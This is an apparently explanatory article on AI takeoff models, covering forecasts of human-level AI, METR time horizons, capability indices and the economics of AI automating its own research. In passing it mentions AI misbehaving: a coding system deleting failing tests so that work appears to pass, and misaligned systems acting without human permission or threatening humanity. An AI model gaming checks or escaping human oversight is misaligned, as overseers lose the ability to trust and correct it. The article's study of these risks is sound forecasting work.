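# Modelling takeoff trajectories to human-level AI and the risks along them

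## What a takeoff model is and where the idea came from

A takeoff model is an account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could go from doing part of human intellectual work to doing all of it, and then far exceed human ability. Most recent models are sets of equations. The modeller enters assumptions about computing power, research effort and the difficulty of finding further improvements, and the equations produce a path, with a date for each milestone and the time between them. Older models are verbal arguments, and many assumptions in the newer equations come from them. People who work on AI safety build these models because the path affects how much time anyone would have to notice and correct an AI system that was going wrong.

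### The basic terms

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A program that beats every chess grandmaster falls far short of this, but a system that could do the desk work of both an accountant and a bridge engineer would be close. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work.

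A timeline is the date when AI reaches a given milestone, such as 2035 in a forecast of human-level AI by that year. Takeoff is the transition from AI that partly automates cognitive work to AI that fully automates or surpasses it, and its speed is measured by the time between two stated milestones. If AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work in 2030 and all of it in 2033, takeoff by that measure would have taken three years.

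Definitions of takeoff use different milestones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, who later built a full simulation of the path, measures it from the point where AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks to the point where it could take over all of them. Two people can therefore expect the same events and still report different takeoff speeds. The meanings of "fast" and "slow" also vary. A takeoff of about a year or less is usually called fast, and one of several years or more is usually called gradual, but AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, lists a usage in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

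Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when half as much compute is needed to reach the same capability. In Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, one operation with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. A developer using the 2025 algorithms and three times as many operations would then have thirty times the effective compute.

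Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A coding system that deletes failing tests when its developers wanted working code is misaligned in a small way. Goal specification is the work of stating the goals a system should pursue, or having the system learn them, so that pursuing them stays safe as the system becomes more capable. For example, an instruction to shorten hospital waiting lists has to rule out turning patients away, as well as loopholes that only a much more capable system would find.

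### Arrival, speed and smoothness

People discussing takeoff often treat three questions as one: when human-level AI will arrive, how fast AI will improve around that point, and whether it will improve smoothly or in jumps. The AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats them separately. A fast takeoff can be continuous if the rapid progress follows a predictable pattern, and a slow one can be discontinuous if it depends on surprising breakthroughs.

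People most often overlook the possibility that takeoff could be both smooth and fast. The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this combination to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though points a millimetre apart differ little in height. Suppose that human-level AI needs a thousand times the effective compute of a system that can do a fifth of cognitive work, and that effective compute grows smoothly. Getting from one to the other takes a little over six years if effective compute triples every year, but only eighteen months if it grows a hundredfold every year.

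Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be depend on each other, and the relationship can run in either direction. Davidson argues that if human-level AI is easy to build, it will arrive early and takeoff will be fast, because the gap between a system that can do a fifth of the tasks and one that can do them all is small. But for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a slower takeoff means it arrives earlier, because AI that speeds up research comes sooner and helps to build the rest. A forecaster who changes an estimate of speed should therefore check how the date changes.

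### From Good's argument to Bostrom's ratio

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the founding argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also attached a condition that people who quote him often omit, which is that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

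Good's argument has a gap, and most later modelling is an attempt to fill it. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumed the process repeats: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, and Ord's use of the term includes cases in which people still do most of the work or the gains soon run out. Whether there is an explosion depends on how large the improvements are, which Good did not estimate. If every step brought half the improvement of the step before, for example, the total could never exceed twice the first improvement, however long the process ran.

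For four decades the discussion stayed largely informal. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom", in a long series of blog posts later collected as a book. Yudkowsky thought a single system could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself. Hanson expected the gains to come from the economy as a whole, with each project contributing only a small part.

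Although Hanson was a gradualist, he had predicted in 1998 that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. He also expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of scanned human brains. The rapid progress of machine learning has made that route look less likely, but his doubt about a single runaway project does not depend on brain emulation coming first.

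*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that Yudkowsky offered as a more compact successor to the debate, calls the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is how much additional ability a system gains by spending its ability on improving itself. The report introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in which Enrico Fermi's team achieved a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in such a pile gives rise to an average of *k* further neutrons. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. This was slow enough to control because the growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge with a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same *k* on their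 own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky then sketched what different values of a metaphorical *k* would mean for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance. An amount of work *w* then yields an improvement of only log(*w*), and reinvesting it yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), a sequence that settles almost at once. With natural logarithms and 1,000 units of work, the yield is 6.908, and reinvestment lifts it to 6.915. Better AI would barely help to build better AI.
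- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Growth would speed up gradually as AI took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description.
- **Explosion (prompt *k* well above 1).** Human ancestors did not need ten times as much evolution for each further substantial gain in cognition. People have also never been able to reinvest the profits of science in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI system could rewrite its software or acquire more hardware without waiting for new chip factories.

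Yudkowsky leaned towards an intelligence explosion, but the evolutionary evidence for it is weak. He called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and the record of how natural selection improved brains is little direct evidence of how hard it is to improve software. The more lasting part of the report is its request that each side write down its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could contradict it. He also thought a very fast takeoff could turn out well or badly, depending on the AI system's goals.

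Bostrom, whose book is also the source of many of the failures that people expect on a fast path, reduced the problem to a ratio:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort each further gain takes. If effort and recalcitrance both rise tenfold, the pace of progress stays the same. If effort rises tenfold but recalcitrance only doubles, progress is five times as fast. The case for a fast takeoff is that effort will climb steeply once AI supplies most of it, while recalcitrance stays flat or rises more slowly.

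Recalcitrance may itself change with effort, and the evidence is mixed on whether it rises or falls. Falling prices in computing and other industries could suggest that it falls, but *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that output in many such industries doubled in less time than costs took to halve, so the steady progress depended on growing effort. In many attempts to optimize a system, returns also shrink as work accumulates. A modeller still has to estimate both quantities in Bostrom's ratio from other sources.

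### Christiano's test

By the late 2010s, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had become the main advocate of the gradualist side. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in the debate. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will usually build it first. He added that an AI system slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would itself transform the world, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that AI had already radically changed. On this view, a slow takeoff means more disruption before superintelligence than a fast one does.

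Christiano also proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years and 100% to double in one. It grows roughly 3% a year today. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* observes that even his slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than any mainstream view does.

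The factor of four has some basis in history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano listed how long world output took to double from the year 0 onwards: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. Each doubling took at least a third as long as the one before it. A one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling would be a sharper acceleration than any of these, though estimates of output in the distant past are rough.

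The test does not separate smooth progress from jumps. An example in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI grows from almost nothing to match human output. With some ordinary growth on top, the economy has therefore already doubled once, and the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, before any four-year doubling. That takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases.

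In an online written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky rejected the argument behind the test. He granted that every powerful system will have precursors but denied that their effects must be proportionate. For example, a nuclear pile just short of critical exists an hour before the critical one but produces almost no power. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution did not select for usefulness, whereas AI developers do, so usefulness should grow more steadily in AI. Yudkowsky answered that the chimpanzee case still shows that a small change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities. The history of one species cannot settle how often that happens, and much of the disagreement depends on what each of them assumes by default.

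Yudkowsky's objection to measuring takeoff by output is stronger. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI system could destroy humanity, partly because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from changing the economy much, so there would be no four-year doubling to observe. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also objects to using economic growth as a proxy. Davidson addresses this by separating capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI improves, from impact takeoff, the speed at which its effects spread. He tentatively expects impact to lag behind capability if AI systems are aligned, since deployment takes time, and to overtake it if misaligned systems begin to act without human permission. Christiano's test measures impact. It is useful because anyone can check it against public statistics, but a dangerous capability could appear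 before those statistics change.

### Why the path matters for funding

The path of a takeoff affects whether to fund safety research now, because it determines how much warning there will be and how much researchers can learn along the way. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that in a slow takeoff, researchers could see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which might make their work several times more valuable, and public alarm could bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much work as had been done before, though both figures are guesses. In a fast takeoff, little of that help would arrive in time. Ord also warns that large jumps between one model and the next would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that research done today should mostly address fast takeoffs, where each additional piece of work matters more. Hanson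 expects a gradual path and would leave much of the spending until later. The case for funding research early therefore depends on how likely a fast takeoff is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord caution against taking one for granted when choosing a wider strategy, because the strategy may itself change the odds.

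## Measuring the distance from current systems to human level

The likelihood of a fast takeoff depends partly on how far current systems are from human level, so every takeoff model needs a threshold for human level and a way to measure the distance to it. Because no human-level system exists to calibrate a scale against, forecasters pick something they can measure today, extend its trend, and decide what value would amount to human level. The trend is usually better documented than the threshold. Forecasters have used computing power relative to the brain, the length of tasks that AI can complete, pooled test scores, revenue and expert opinion.

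### Computing power compared with the brain

The oldest method treats the human brain as evidence that a certain amount of computation is enough for human-level thought. Forecasters estimate that amount and work out when computers will provide it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a short history of the method in its post *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

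These early estimates compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. But a computer fast enough to run a mind still needs the right program, so Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it would perform about 10^24 in its first thirty years, or roughly 10^9 seconds. An AI system might need far more, because evolution has already shaped the brain a child is born with. Cotra also estimated future algorithmic progress, converted it into effective compute, and arrived at a median date of 2050.

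The method fails if the brain is a poor guide to what machine learning needs, and the estimated requirement is uncertain by many powers of ten. An error in the requirement shifts the date less when effective compute grows quickly, and it has grown faster than the modellers expected. Davidson's simulation, which also bases its training requirement on the brain, originally gave 2040, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move this to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group considers the method's record surprisingly good. That seems generous, since Moravec's first date was wrong and the others have yet to be tested.

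### METR's time horizon

Forecasters now rely more on what AI systems can do. The most influential measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The METR team, which included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), timed people with relevant expertise on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. The shortest took seconds and the longest took hours. The team then gave the same tasks to 13 AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

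*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, although the model may finish them in minutes.

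*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In spring 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The original paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With the larger set of tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), the doubling time was 196.5 days for the whole period, 130.8 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

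METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the newest models could already do some of the hardest, so the upper end of the curve depends on a handful of results. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical accident. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. Choices in the analysis also matter more near this ceiling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. This is only about a third of a doubling, so it matters much less for forecasts than the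 lack of hard tasks.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

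Even with longer tasks, it is unclear what a long horizon means. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) observed that all its tasks at the time were self-contained, whereas most human work lasting months involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace an employee who gets feedback from a manager, or only one who works alone, and METR had no tasks that could distinguish the two. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores every task, that few tasks penalise mistakes, and that the people METR timed were few and unrepresentative.

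A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress from GPT-4 to o1 covered most of that easier range, which probably makes a trend line through those years steeper.

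### From 16 hours to a work-year

Suppose human level means a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, or about one work-year. To get there from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which is about seven doublings. Counting from spring 2026, it would reach a work-year around the end of 2027 if it doubles every 89 days (about 20 months in total), in the summer of 2028 if it doubles every four months (about 28 months), or in the spring of 2030 if it doubles every seven months (about 49 months).

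A lower threshold for human level makes these dates earlier. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR used a work-month of 167 hours, which is only 3.4 doublings away. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the dates later, because METR's original paper found 80% horizons to be roughly five times shorter. That lowers the starting point to about 3.2 hours and adds 2.3 doublings to the forecast.

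| Finishing line | Doublings needed | Months at 89 days each | Months at 4 months each | Months at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Work-month, 80% success | 5.7 | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Work-year, 50% success | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| Work-year, 80% success | 9.3 | 27 | 37 | 65 |

Even an 80% success rate is a modest standard for work that nobody checks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability. A fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons corresponds to *b* of about 0.86 in METR's curve. If the curve kept that shape, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would reach 99% only on tasks of under five minutes. Few tests can check the curve at 99%, but the calculation shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

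The doubling time may not stay constant either. In its note on limits, METR accepts that there is a good argument for an infinite horizon at human level, because such a system could do tasks of any length that people can. To reach an infinite horizon, growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. If each takes 10% longer, seven doublings take 38 months.

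There is little data for choosing between these patterns. The AI Futures Model uses time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, meaning AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* points out that changing the model's assumption about faster-than-exponential growth can move that milestone from 2028 to 2049. The time horizon required for an automated coder is also a judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced his required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this brought the date forward by about six months.

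### Tests and real work

Data from inside AI companies put current systems further from human level than the benchmark does. In November OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures, relayed by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

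In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam bases his case against short timelines mainly on the gap between benchmark results and real work. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference comes from the choice of human baseline. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

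A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continued, the benchmark's doubling time would be the wrong one to extrapolate. However, this evidence covers only four months at one company, and its success rates on longer tasks more than doubled between March and the November report.

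### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, covers more than software. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical model that estimates each test's difficulty and each system's capability. This lets Epoch compare systems that took different tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the lead.

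The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Epoch estimate that iXBT cites. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to the recent estimates from METR's data.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a forecasting forum, reports that progress on both measures became about twice as fast in 2024, and predicts slower progress once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a large share of computing budgets. But *General capability*, a critique of capability scales, argues that the 2024 acceleration may be an artefact common to both measures, because the benchmarks depend partly on the models available. It also compares the ECI with IQ, where a gain of 15 points need not mean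 the same improvement at every level.

No score on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to human level, and a single score can hide large differences between domains. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that led the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

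The most alarming recent reading comes from a version of the index that Anthropic uses internally. On 5 November METR reported on an 11-week investigation at the company, which found that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the rate rose from roughly 15 to 29 points a year, and that other assumptions about test difficulty produced ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

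Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also gave two caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it could overstate the real improvement, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch's estimate for the field.

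### Revenue and the speed of coding

Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, which no benchmark measures. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

The group gives this calculation some weight but acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Extrapolating from a short run of exceptional growth can produce impossible results. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, relays an extrapolation by the podcaster Rob Wiblin in which Anthropic alone would account for all of world output by early 2028. It is also unclear what level of revenue would indicate human-level AI. Competition could push prices down while AI improved, and customers could spend heavily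 on systems that still needed constant supervision.

A newer measure with a clearer endpoint is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, subtract one from this speed-up factor, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that the factor was 2 in August 2026, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. On these estimates, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

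The uncertain part is the starting point, which is how much AI already speeds up work. A METR study measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 times. At the same growth rate, the forecast date for an automated coder is spring 2029 if the starting speed-up is 1.2 and autumn 2027 if it is 4.

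### Surveys, platforms and the effect of definitions

Expert surveys don't require choosing a single trend, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for automating every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year difference is hard to defend. The AI Futures Project also notes that answers changed greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year for a given probability. At the end of 2025, an aggregate of the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

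The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of AI experts, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reported a much later date. The median expert expected human-level AI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true, so the median date without it would be later.

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

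Differing definitions explain only a little of the gap between 2027 and 2050. A superhuman AI researcher has to master one field, while the institute's panel was asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation in which AI lagged could delay that milestone for years. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This is close to the panel's definition, yet the forecasts are still more than twenty years apart. Definitions would explain more of the gap if panellists read far more into "every occupation" than its literal meaning, as those in the 2023 survey may have done.

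Timing accounts for some of the rest, because the institute surveyed its panel in the spring, before METR's report on Anthropic, which was the largest single influence on the new AI Futures forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The report is a weak basis for such a large revision, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of the group's concerns, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

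The larger disagreement is over whether the yardsticks measure the right thing. If the horizon grew from 16 hours in spring 2026 to a work-year only in 2050, each doubling would take about three and a half years, six times the slowest doubling time in the worked example. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 is therefore more likely to believe that a work-year on METR's scale would still fall well short of human level than to expect such slow doubling. The poor results on judgement in METR's November update and the failures on Epoch's everyday work support that belief, but they do not show how quickly these weaknesses in current models will shrink.

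## The feedback loop when AI does AI research

The weaknesses of current AI models will probably shrink faster if AI does more of the research to fix them. Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends, as in Bostrom's ratio, on how fast research effort grows compared with the difficulty of finding further improvements. Most recent takeoff models use an equation to compare these two effects, which economists developed long before AI could do research.

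### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises the level of technology. Applied to AI, it is:

*rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- *λ* (lambda), which is at most 1, is how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make discoveries only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
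- *β* (beta), which is above 0, is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate by about a fifth, unless the workforce grows.

With a fixed number of human researchers, efficiency therefore grows by a smaller percentage each year. AI changes this because better software also enlarges the workforce. Suppose AI can do all of the research, so that *L = C × A*, where *C* is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, assuming the improvements reduce the compute needed to run AI as well as to train it. If efficiency triples every year, the workforce grows a hundredfold in just over four years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*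 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

Putting *C × A* in place of *L* gives:

*rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A^(λ−β)* if compute stays fixed. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the ratio is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency keeps growing exponentially.

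Papers on this subject use *r* for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because growth accelerates when either exceeds 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, *r* is 1.3 in Ord's notation and 2 in Chan and colleagues' notation.

### What the threshold means in months

Suppose AI has taken over all AI research, λ is 0.6, and efficiency first doubles in four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β at 0.3, this factor is 0.81, so the doublings take 4 months, 3.2 months, 2.6 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into about 21 months.

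| β | Returns (λ/β) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 | 19 months | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 67 months | no finite limit |

With β at 0.75, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the tenth takes ten months. Even so, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in five and a half years. With β at 0.5, returns are above 1, but ten doublings still take 30 months, compared with 40 if every doubling took four months. Returns above 1 therefore do not guarantee a fast takeoff. The speed depends on how far above 1 they are, how long the first doubling takes, and how many doublings separate the two milestones.

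Taken literally, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 21 months if β is 0.3. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this. Progress would hit a limit first, although the curve could still be a good description over a very wide range of capabilities. He also shows that the infinity comes partly from the form of the equation. If the rate of change were proportional to *A × log(A)*, growth would eventually outpace every exponential but would always stay finite. Real growth could approach infinity only if the time an AI system needs to produce its improved successor (the generation time) shrank towards zero.

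The equation also leaves out improvements in the AI researchers' intelligence. *A* measures how efficiently they run, so an explosion in *A* means many more researchers of the same quality, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns

It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency and effort both triple in a year, λ/β is 1.

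*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) bases its analysis on a ratio of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper among studies whose estimates imply that software progress does not accelerate on its own when the research workforce is fixed, so an explosion needs AI to add to the workforce. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also models a workforce of humans and AI in which the AI share rises over time.

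Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of the returns ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research, the returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. However, the data are limited and come from a period when people did nearly all the work.

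The newest estimate is closer to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, as Jones's equation does, because it implies that enough first-year students could outperform the best AI researcher in the world and that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all.

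AI's capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI cannot do limit research output. In Tadepalli's model, output with unlimited AI labour can reach at most *(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))* times its level without AI, where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ is how easily one task can substitute for another. With his value of 0.61 for σ, AI that could do half of the tasks would raise output at most sixfold, however efficient it became. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

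Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based on the growth of METR's time horizon and an assumption about how many research tasks are very long. His estimate for efficiency is only 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). He then ran simulations with values drawn from the uncertainty in each input, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. That share ranged from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

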